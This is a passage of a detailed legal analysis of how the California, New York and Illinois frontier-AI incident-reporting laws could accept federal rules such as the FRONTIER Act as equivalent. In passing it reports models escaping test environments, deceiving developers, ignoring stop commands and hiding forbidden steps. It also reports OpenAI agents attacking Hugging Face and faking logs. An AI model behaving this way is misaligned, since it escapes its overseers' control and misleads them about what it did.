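This matters most with voluntary guidance. Suppose the office has designated guidance that asks for a report within ten days of any loss of control, harmful or not, and a company has declared that it will follow it. On Monday one of the company's models escapes from a test environment and hurts nobody. On Wednesday the company revokes its declaration. California's own definition doesn't cover a harmless loss of control, so the company no longer has to report the escape to anyone, unless the model also deceived the company in a way the definition covers. If the office had designated a binding federal regulation instead, the company would still have to report to the federal agency, and revoking its declaration would spare it only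 the state penalty.

The office could try to prevent this by writing a notice period into its regulation. A company might object that the statute lets it withdraw freely, and the text gives that objection some support. But withdrawal shouldn't erase a past breach, because the violation occurs when the company fails to meet the federal rule.

If a federal rule allowed 20 days to report and a company withdrew on day 18, California's 15 days would already have passed. The clause does not specify whether the company would then be late or get a new deadline, so a careful company would file with the state before withdrawing.

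### New York's version

New York's clause, in subdivisions 8 to 10 of section 1422, has the same two conditions as California's, the same declaration, the same rules on breach and revocation, and an optional designation by regulation. The law firm Davis Polk says the state office's role is to approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting. The two clauses differ only slightly in wording, but one difference fixes the main weakness in California's.

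In New York, a developer that relies on a federal rule must send the state office copies of its federal critical safety incident reports at the same time as it sends them to the federal authorities. This adds almost no burden for the developer and fits the legislature's wish for prompt reports.

The copy rule has two possible gaps. First, it covers reports that the federal standards "required". A developer following voluntary guidance might argue that the guidance only recommended the report, but this argument is weak because the developer's declaration made the guidance compulsory for it under state law. Second, the state defines "critical safety incident". If a federal rule covered more events than New York's law, a company could claim that it had to send copies only for events within the state's definition. It would then have to classify every event under state law, which the clause was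 meant to avoid, so most companies would probably send copies of every report.

New York's clause is also worded more narrowly than California's, but the two have about the same practical scope. In New York, a developer that meets the federal rule counts as complying with subdivision 3, which requires the 72-hour report and the 24-hour notice. Large developers must still send the regular summaries of internal-use risk that the same section requires. California's clause covers its whole section on reporting, but the duty to send these summaries is in a different section, so its clause doesn't cover them either. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, reads both clauses as covering only incident reporting.

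Section 1429, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), also lets the office consider requiring developers to report further information, such as details gathered after an incident. These extra requirements would still apply to a developer that had declared, because the clause excuses it only from subdivision 3. For the same reason, they wouldn't make it harder for a federal rule to qualify.

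### What Illinois demands and what it offers

Section 17 of the Illinois Act, headed "Interoperability", sets more conditions and offers a larger benefit. The quotations below come from the Senate's engrossed bill on the Illinois General Assembly's site, which predates final passage. Two firms' summaries of the signed law agree with it on the main points, but a developer who needs the exact wording should check the enacted law, Public Act 104-0538.

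The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security makes the designation on its website after consulting the Attorney General, without adopting a regulation. This procedure is quicker than California's and easier to reverse. The agency must also publish a process for making declarations.

In Illinois, the federal rule has to pass the same test on incident reporting as in California and New York, and two harder ones. It must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk "in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act". In the other two states, that purpose alone is enough. In Illinois, the rule must also use similar methods, probably something like the Act's published safety frameworks and risk assessments.

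The rule must also require large developers to undergo independent audits that are equivalent to the state's or stricter. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies this as the main contrast with the other two laws. It is an awkward condition to apply, for two reasons:

- The federal audits must cover both the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting. The state's own audit covers compliance with section 10, on safety frameworks, while the duty to report incidents is in section 15. A framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so a state auditor would look at part of the subject, but the Act does not clearly require an audit of the reports themselves. On this point there is little for a federal rule to be equivalent *to*.
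- The state's audits don't start until 2028, but the equivalence clause takes effect on 1 January 2027. For a year, a federal rule will need an audit requirement in order to replace a state law whose own audits have not begun.

A developer that meets the federal rule counts as complying with "this Act". Read literally, this excuses the developer from the whole Act, including the safety framework, the state audit, the annual disclosure statement with its fee, and the whistleblower protections. That is hard to accept for the whistleblower protections, since a federal rule could be designated without protecting whistleblowers at all. Morrison Foerster reads the clause more narrowly, as covering only the state requirements that correspond to the federal ones. This reading fits better with the phrase "to the extent" and with the conditions, which compare the two regimes only on reporting, risk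 and audits.

The Illinois text is also vague about how a developer's deemed compliance ends. If a federal rule no longer qualifies, the agency must update the guidance on its website, but the clause lists only revocation by the developer as ending deemed compliance. A court would probably hold that a rule the agency has removed from its list is no longer "designated". A developer could still argue that it was entitled to rely on the rule until the agency told it otherwise.

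| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Optional, by regulation | Optional, by regulation | Mandatory, on the agency's website |
| Reporting standard to match | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, in ways equivalent to the Act |
| Independent audits | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Copies of federal reports to the state | No | Yes | No |
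| State duties that the federal rule can replace | The incident reporting section | The 72-hour report and 24-hour notice | The Act, or the corresponding parts of it |

In all three states, a federal report can take the place of a state report, but not the reverse. Illinois and New York add their duties to those under other laws, so a company can't use a state report to satisfy a federal rule.

### A duty to designate when nothing qualifies

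The Illinois agency "shall" designate "one or more" federal rules that meet all the conditions. If no federal rule meets them, the agency can't obey this instruction as written.

The better reading is that the agency must designate whatever federal rules qualify, and has nothing to designate until one does. Morrison Foerster's wording supports this, since it says the agency must designate "any" federal rules that meet the conditions. The agency can't designate the nearest match instead, because the conditions are as mandatory as the duty to designate, and ignoring them would let companies replace their obligations under the Act with something weaker. The agency can still publish the declaration process, which doesn't depend on there being a federal rule.

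Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* similarly treats the clause as a provision for the future, under which compliance with federal law will satisfy Illinois law if the federal government enacts substantially equivalent requirements. The article omits that the agency must also designate the federal law and the developer must declare that it will rely on that law.

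The word "shall" would matter once a federal rule was a good candidate for equivalence. If the state agency ignored that rule, a developer in California or New York could do little except lobby, but a developer in Illinois could ask a court to order the agency to act. The developer would probably succeed only in a clear case, because courts are reluctant to order an agency to reach a particular conclusion on a matter of judgement, such as whether a rule is "substantially equivalent".

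### One invented federal rule under all three clauses

Suppose a federal agency adopts a binding regulation on frontier models, intended to detect catastrophic risk. It copies the states' definition of a critical safety incident and their 24-hour notice, but with four differences:

- It covers any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt.
- It leaves out deception by a model.
- It allows 30 days for a report.
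- It requires no audit.

| Feature of the federal rule | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control without harm | Stricter | Stricter | Stricter |
| No deception | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| 30 days | Weaker, twice the state's limit | Weaker, ten times the state's limit | Weaker, ten times the state's limit |
| No audit | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Fails a condition |
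| Result | Probably fails, but arguable | Fails | Fails |

Illinois is the easiest case, because the lack of an audit is enough to disqualify the invented rule. The rule also has nothing like the Act's safety frameworks, so it would probably fail on risk mitigation too.

The question is nearly as easy to answer for New York. Its legislature chose 72 hours, so it can hardly have regarded 30 days as substantially the same. The copy requirement wouldn't help, because the state would get its copy when the federal agency got the original, which could be on the thirtieth day.

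California's case is harder to judge. A 30-day deadline is twice the 15 days the state allows, but the 24-hour notice would still cover the most urgent cases, and the office might accept the longer deadline for other cases if the federal rule were otherwise better. That depends on how the office weighs a rule that is broader on one element and narrower on another.

The office could compare the rules element by element and reject any federal rule that was clearly weaker on an important one. The wording leans toward this approach, because it is the federal "standards or requirements" that must be equivalent or stricter. "Stricter" is also easy to apply to a single element, such as a deadline, but hard to apply to a rule that is stricter on loss of control and weaker on deception. The invented rule would fail this test because it omits deception, the only part of California's definition that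 can apply before anyone is harmed.

Or the office could compare the rules as a whole and ask which would give the authorities more information. The invented rule does well under this approach because it would have required a report on each of the more than 80 losses of control that the Attorney General says OpenAI admitted, provided that they involved frontier models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. A rule that covered harmless escapes would help fill that gap. An element-by-element test would also leave the clause with little use, because almost any federal rule that Congress did not copy from California would fail it.

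The two approaches can be partly reconciled by asking whether the federal rule would reveal nearly all the incidents that the state's rule would. Under this test, extra reports on other subjects don't make up for a missing category, but a federal category that overlaps with the missing one does count. A federal rule on loss of control would have covered the Hugging Face breach, including the faked logs, even if the rule didn't mention deception. But it might miss a model that kept to its assigned task and hid a forbidden step from its developer. Whether the omission of deception is substantial therefore depends on how broadly the federal rule defines loss of control. The test is stricter than an overall comparison but allows the federal rule to have a different structure, so it seems the best fit for a clause that says "substantially equivalent" rather than "identical".

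Shortening the federal deadline to 72 hours would remove the timing objection in all three states. Illinois would still reject the rule because it doesn't require an audit, while California and New York would have to decide how to handle deception. They might designate the rule for every kind of incident except deception, so that companies kept reporting deception to the state. The clauses don't mention partial designation, but both states act by regulation, and a regulation can limit its own scope. The phrase "to the extent" also gives some support for partial designation.

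A change in California's law could also alter the comparison. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Governor Newsom asked state agencies in September 2026 how to extend mandatory reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". If the legislature made that change, the invented rule would lose its one advantage over the state's but keep its weaknesses.

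Suppose New York and Illinois had designated the invented rule anyway, and a developer had declared under both clauses. On 1 March 2027, one of its models escapes from a test without hurting anyone. The federal report is due on 31 March, but the developer files it on 10 April. Neither state's own definition covers a harmless escape, but the late report violates both states' laws.

The violation would not necessarily lead to a fine in both states. New York's penalties apply to a large developer that fails to report "an incident" as the state law's reporting section requires, according to IRMI, and that section contains the equivalence clause. Illinois's penalties apply to a failure to report a *critical safety incident* as section 15 requires, and a harmless escape is not one. Under the Illinois clause, the late report would therefore violate the Act but would not clearly lead to a fine.

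### What the agencies have done so far

As of 6 December 2026, none of the three states has announced a designation or a proposal for one. They have had little reason to do so, because there is no mandatory federal regime for frontier models.

New York is still building the office that would apply its clause, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported in September that DIGIT had just hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that by mid-November DIGIT had opened registration for large developers and the state's Attorney General had set up an AI enforcement unit. The New York clause and the Illinois duty to designate both take effect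 on 1 January.

California has had the power to designate since January 2026, but its policy is moving towards stricter rules of its own. On 18 November the state published recommendations that it set baseline safety standards itself, rather than leave them to companies, and that it expand incident reporting. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) contrasts California's approach with the voluntary one in Washington. The Office of Emergency Services, which would make any designation, was consulted on the recommendations. It therefore seems unlikely to accept voluntary federal guidance as a substitute soon, even though the statute probably allows it.

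The most detailed outside advice on carrying out SB 53 came eight days earlier in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check what they say. The report lists early choices that will shape the system, including which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. It also says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

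The summary of the Carnegie report doesn't discuss the equivalence clause, but its reasoning fairly clearly implies that, if the law's purpose is to gather evidence, California should designate a federal rule only if the state will also see the reports. The office could try to add New York's copy requirement to its regulation, though a developer might object that the statute doesn't mention one. The advice may have some influence in the office because Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, now works there.

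The office's first annual report on critical safety incidents, due on 1 January 2027, will give California its first official figures on how much information it could lose through a designation. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no filing for it yet. If the report shows that companies filed almost nothing in the law's first year, the state would lose little information by accepting federal reports, and a broader federal rule would look more attractive.

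## Whether any federal rule would count as equivalent

As of 6 December 2026, no federal rule in force could replace a state incident report. The closest one in force or in preparation covers hacking, and the White House's arrangements with AI companies are voluntary. One bill in the House of Representatives would probably meet the conditions in all three states, but it would also forbid the states to require incident reports, so their equivalence clauses would have no effect.

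### The federal cyber reporting rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Critical infrastructure companies will have to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). This requirement has not taken effect because CISA has not issued the final rule.

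The agency missed its September target. It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). On 10 November, Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule was still awaiting review. Its scope is also unsettled. CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered most large companies in the information technology sector, which probably includes the biggest AI developers. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, expect changes after public meetings in June.

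CIRCIA would cover the theft of a frontier model's weights better than the state laws do, because a serious loss of confidential data would be enough for a report even if nobody was hurt. But it would miss most of the other events. A model that deceives its developer, for example, hasn't necessarily caused a cyber incident. The duty to report also falls on the company that suffers an intrusion, so Hugging Face would have had to report the July breach, if the rule covered it, but OpenAI would not have had to report the attack its agents carried out there.

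Even a broader CIRCIA would not meet the states' condition about a federal law's purpose. Congress wrote it to protect infrastructure from hackers, and it treats an attack by an AI model like any other. Autonomous cyberattacks are one of the listed routes to catastrophic risk, so the laws overlap, but their purposes still differ. Illinois would also reject CIRCIA because it doesn't require audits of AI developers.

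### How CIRCIA recognises other agencies' reports

CIRCIA has its own equivalence rule, which is older and stricter than those in the state AI laws. A company doesn't have to report to CISA if a law, regulation or contract already requires it to give "substantially similar" information to another federal agency within a substantially similar time. The exception, in section 681b of title 6 of the US Code, applies only once CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a mechanism for sharing the reports.

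Under CISA's 2024 proposal, another agency's deadline would count as similar only if it let that agency pass the report to CISA before CIRCIA's own deadline. An agency that gave companies 15 days, as California does, therefore could not qualify for incidents that CISA wants reported within 72 hours.

The main difference from the state clauses is that CISA always receives the information. California could designate a federal rule and never receive a report made under it. New York avoids this by requiring the developer to send copies, while CIRCIA requires the agencies to pass on the information. CIRCIA also excludes voluntary guidance, because the other report must be compulsory, and it requires no declaration from the company.

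The exception is weak because it depends on cooperation between agencies. If an agency refuses to sign an agreement, the companies it regulates must report twice, however similar the two forms are. This is a real problem for utilities, which can owe reports on a single incident to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions, as Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Nobody has used the exception yet because CIRCIA does not yet require anyone to report.

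Under CIRCIA, only a report to another federal agency can replace a report to CISA. A developer whose weights were stolen couldn't satisfy CIRCIA by reporting the theft to California, even if that report contained everything CISA required.

### Agreements and voluntary commitments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models under agreements with their developers. The first agreements date from August 2024, when its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, arranged with OpenAI and Anthropic to get access to major new models before and after release. These agreements concern testing and research. The states can also designate only a federal law, regulation or guidance document, so an agreement with one company would not qualify.

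An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework under which the government can vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary (Newsday, 2026). The framework's purpose might meet the condition, since it deals with severe risks. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the framework contains no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models.

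The White House also planned to keep the framework secret. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish it. Until that happens, a state can hardly designate it, because developers and courts must be able to read a rule to judge whether a company has met it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general) followed on 29 September. Its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

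If a federal agency issues those standards, they could count as a guidance document. To qualify, they would also have to specify which incidents a company should report, to whom and by when. Standards for *internal* controls may cover only how a company organises itself. An instruction to keep a log of incidents, for example, would not be a reporting standard. The outside auditors could help meet Illinois's audit condition, but they wouldn't make up for a missing reporting rule. The accord will probably not qualify in any of the states, though nobody can be sure before the standards appear.

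In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two other agencies published practices for handling incidents in AI training. These practices have the right form and could qualify in California or New York if they are specific enough to enforce, but Illinois would also require audits.

### The FRONTIER Act

The strongest candidate is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, developed the bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

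The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes the term "critical safety incident" and most of its definition from the state laws. The main changes broaden the definition.

| Element | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification or copying of weights | Only if death or bodily injury results | No harm needed |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Yes | Yes |
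| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No harm needed |
| Deception of the developer | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who can be fined for not reporting | Large frontier developers | Every frontier developer |
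| Maximum fine | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million per violation, for each day it continues |

The definition of catastrophic risk is also slightly wider than in the state laws, because it adds help with cyber weapons to the ways such a risk can arise. The injury and damage thresholds are the same.

Under this bill, a developer would have to report stolen weights within 72 hours of having reason to believe the theft occurred, even if nobody had died. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have been reportable too, as a loss of control. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, similarly interprets the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment.

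The bill doesn't define "loss of control", and the gap matters more here than in the state laws, where the phrase matters only after somebody has been hurt, which is rare. Under the bill, a developer might have to decide every week whether something like an agent ignoring a stop command for four seconds meant that the agent was out of control. The wording on weights has a similar problem, since an engineer who opens a file without permission has made "unauthorized access". The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive the reports, could ask for more information by regulation, but the bill gives no explicit power to narrow the list of events.

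The federal bill seems to meet California's conditions easily. It covers every event on the state's list, sets a shorter deadline and is clearly about catastrophic risk. New York's deadline is 72 hours, the same as the bill's, and a developer would only have to send the state a copy of its report. If the bill became law, both states could designate it as equivalent with little dispute.

Illinois is harder because of its audit condition. The federal bill requires large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit of whether they comply with their own safety frameworks, which must cover how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. That is close to the state's audit, but the bill defines "large" differently, as more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million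 on AI would need an audit in Illinois but not under the bill. Few companies are likely to fit that description, so a court would probably accept the federal audit as substantially the same.

A designation might not last, because the Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. If the computing threshold rose to 10^27 operations, developers of smaller frontier models would no longer have to report to the federal government, and each state would have to decide whether the federal rule was still equivalent.

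Under the bill, state attorneys general could also opt in to receive the federal incident reports, which California might otherwise never see, and could sue to collect the federal penalties. The most California could recover for a report ten days late would rise from $1 million to $10 million. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports now, would depend on the Attorney General to pass them on.

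### Other drafts in Congress

No other proposal offers the states as clear a reporting rule. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced another plan on 19 November, but an outline has no legal force and no state could designate it as equivalent.

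*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and tell it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment if they found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York also sets a 72-hour deadline, but the states require developers to report events, whereas these evaluators would report risks found in scheduled assessments. The evaluators' duty alone wouldn't be equivalent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

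None of this is likely to become law in the next few weeks. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that haven't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Obernolte and Trahan would then have to reintroduce theirs, possibly with a different definition.

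| Candidate | What it makes reportable | Deadline | Binding? | Aimed at catastrophic risk from AI? | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | Yes, once the rule is final | No | No |
| CAISI agreements | Nothing known | None known | Only on the companies that sign | Partly | No, wrong legal form |
| Framework under the June order | No known incident rule | None known | No | Partly | No, while it is secret |
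| White House accord | No known incident rule | None known | No | Unclear | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | The states' four kinds of event, three of them without any need for harm | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Yes, if enacted | Yes | Probably, but it would displace the state laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risks that evaluators find | 72 hours after the assessment | Yes, if enacted | Yes | Probably not |

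### Why preemption would make the clauses pointless

Equivalence and preemption both let a company file one report instead of several. Under an equivalence clause, the state keeps its reporting requirement but chooses to accept a federal report as fulfilling it. Preemption removes the state requirement whether or not the state agrees, so an equivalence clause would have nothing to apply to.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would remove that duty by barring states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three state frontier laws as examples of laws the clause targets.

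A state could argue that its rule is not "new". California's duty has applied since January 2026, so it would be older than the federal law. Or "new" might mean "additional", and then a state rule that a company could satisfy entirely through its federal report might survive. Neither argument is strong, because the section forbids states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and a court would probably give some weight to the sponsors' list of targets.

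If Congress instead passed everything in the bill except section 9, the federal rule would be a minimum standard. A developer whose weights had been stolen would have to report the theft to the federal government, and if somebody was then hurt, it would also have to report in three states. The equivalence clauses would then become useful, because the developer could make a declaration in each state and file a single federal report, with a copy to New York. The states could still revoke a designation if the federal rule became weaker, and add new events to their own definitions.

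A federal minimum standard would give companies less certainty than preemption because California and New York wouldn't have to designate the federal law as equivalent. A developer could still have to file four reports, and it might also have to track changes in three state definitions.

Timing is another difference. Section 9 has no delayed start, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the federal reporting system. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the state duties would end that day and the federal system might not open until 28 August. In between, a developer would still have to warn law enforcement about an imminent danger to life, but it would have nowhere to send an ordinary report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns of the same kind of gap in a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law. Congress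 could close the gap by delaying preemption until the federal system opens.

The bill wouldn't preempt generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. These seem to include the unfair competition and public nuisance laws that California is using against OpenAI. A state could still sue after a disaster, but it couldn't require its own notice of the events that came before.

### The administration's campaign against state laws

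Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard would be an obvious candidate for designation, but the commission has not adopted one, and its powers over communications probably do not extend to the safety of AI models.

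An executive order can't displace a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it. Courts can strike down a state law on other grounds, such as interference with interstate commerce, but none has struck down any of the three frontier laws.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress set a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would preempt state AI laws imposing undue burdens, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud and on protecting consumers and children, and would still decide how they use AI themselves. The administration argues that states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. Under this division, incident reporting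 by developers would be a federal matter.

Congress has since moved towards narrower preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan released a broad draft in June, the Great American AI Act, which would block state laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's wording could preempt all three frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act, which came seven weeks later, would preempt state laws only on subjects it regulates itself. But its preemption has no three-year limit, so it is in one respect harsher than the draft on state incident-reporting laws.

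### One federal definition or several

Obernolte is the most prominent supporter of a single definition in Congress. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* describes the FRONTIER Act as an effort to replace a patchwork with uniform national standards. The White House also supports one standard, and Anthropic's draft would preempt some state laws. The best practical argument for a single definition is that engineers in an emergency shouldn't have to apply several at once. A single agency would also see every incident in the country and could notice when two companies had the same kind of failure.

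The patchwork argument is weaker for incident reporting than for AI law in general, because the three state definitions are already identical. The laws differ in their deadlines, recipients and equivalence clauses. Congress could remove those differences without much trouble, but so could California by adopting a 72-hour deadline.

A better argument for the federal definition is that it covers more. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the bill, said of the July breach that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. California's current law would not have required its disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) describes the state laws as experiments that could supply a blueprint for federal legislation. The FRONTIER Act uses them this way, borrowing the states' definition and filling its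 largest gap.

Opponents of preemption want a federal minimum that states can exceed. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen, wrote that Congress shouldn't "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident isn't weaker, but the objection applies more strongly to what might happen later. A state legislature can amend its definition within a year, as New York did, and California is already considering wider reports on loss of control. If a preemptive federal definition missed a new kind of failure, states could do nothing until Congress acted. The industry would also have only one regulator to lobby.

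Others accept some preemption. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the June draft as written but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". Nat Purser, policy director at AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

The choice between a federal minimum standard and preemption depends mostly on how far one trusts the federal agency to keep its rule strong. A minimum standard that uses the FRONTIER Act's definition would achieve most of what supporters of uniformity want if the states designated it promptly. They would have good reason to, because they would get more information from the federal reports than they get under their own laws now. Preemption would be better if states kept adding small differences that produced paperwork but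 little information. So far they have mostly copied one another, so the minimum standard seems worth trying first.

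## Recognising reports made to other states or to the European Union

None of the three state laws gives any effect to a report made to another state or to the European Union. The California section reproduced by Counsel Stack lets the state designate "federal laws, regulations, or guidance documents", and the New York and Illinois laws use the same words. A developer that has reported an event to New York or the European Union therefore still has to meet California's reporting duty.

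A company would have only a weak argument that a state may designate a foreign guidance document such as the EU's Code of Practice. The argument depends on reading "federal" as describing only "laws", but an adjective at the head of a list normally applies to the whole list, and New York's clause later refers to "such federal standards" and copies of reports sent to "federal authorities". More plausibly, if a federal agency issued guidance telling developers to report incidents on the Code's terms, a state could consider designating that guidance.

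New York and Illinois require a large developer's safety framework to describe how it incorporates international standards, so a company can build one framework around the EU Code and publish it for both states. It can also copy its European account of an incident into a state form, but it still has to file with the state.

### Recognition between the three states

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and thinks they have set a de facto national compliance standard. The states define a critical safety incident identically and require almost the same few items in a report, so one state could accept another's report without losing much information.

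Because of the deadlines, accepting another state's report would work better for California than for New York or Illinois. A developer must report to New York or Illinois within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has occurred, and it will form that belief no later than when it "discovers" the incident in California's sense. If California accepted a copy of the New York report, it would get the same information well before its own 15-day deadline, whereas New York could wait 12 days longer than it does now if it accepted California's report.

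Such a clause would also be safer if it recognised only reports that the developer had actually filed. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Suppose a California laboratory runs an unreleased model entirely outside New York and the model injures somebody. If California treated any developer "in compliance with New York's law" as compliant, the laboratory could claim to have complied without reporting the injury, because New York's law would not require a report.

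Accepting one report in place of another would save developers a few sentences of paperwork per state. They would probably care more about avoiding a separate penalty in each state for the same missed incident.

### OpenAI's request to California

The best-known proposal for foreign recognition came while SB 53 was still before the California legislature. On 11 August 2025 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Newsom, asking the state to treat developers as compliant "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP", meaning the Code of Practice, or when they enter a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the Code, and it already worked with the federal testing centre, CAISI.

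Lehane argued that state rules would duplicate these bodies' work, and that the bodies could run tests beyond any state's capacity, including tests that need national security expertise. He also warned in the letter that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese competitors. OpenAI (2025) repeated the request in a public post the next day, presenting it as an alternative to a patchwork of state laws.

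The point about capacity is fair for model testing but has little bearing on incident reports, which the letter doesn't mention. A state office needs no security clearance to receive a short statement that a model has hurt someone.

*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical reply on Substack by nomadsvagabonds, separates harmonisation, where governments align their definitions and cut repeated paperwork but each keeps its power to enforce, from substitution, where meeting one government's framework automatically counts as meeting another's. The post argues that OpenAI asked for substitution and called it harmonisation. It adds that the Code is voluntary, that CAISI's agreements cover specific tests, and that SB 53 would make companies publish safety protocols that the Code lets them keep mostly private. Several sentences that the post attributes to the letter don't appear in the published version,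 but its reading of the request is right.

Its objection that the Code is voluntary is weaker than it seems, because California's own clause probably allows the state to designate voluntary federal guidance. The clause and OpenAI's proposal differ in what the developer has to do. California treats a developer as compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the designated standard, and falling short violates state law. Under OpenAI's proposal, signing the Code would have been enough. A company could have signed it, followed it for the models it sold in Europe and neglected it for a model available only to Americans, and California would have had no breach to act on.

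The law that Newsom signed the following month accepted neither the Code nor an agreement with CAISI as a substitute.

A year later, in August 2026, OpenAI instead called for SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI describes its strategy as "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that eventually become the national standard. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings over SB 53, replied that this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". The approach is closer to harmonisation than to recognition, since every state would still receive its own reports.

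### Illinois's SB 3444

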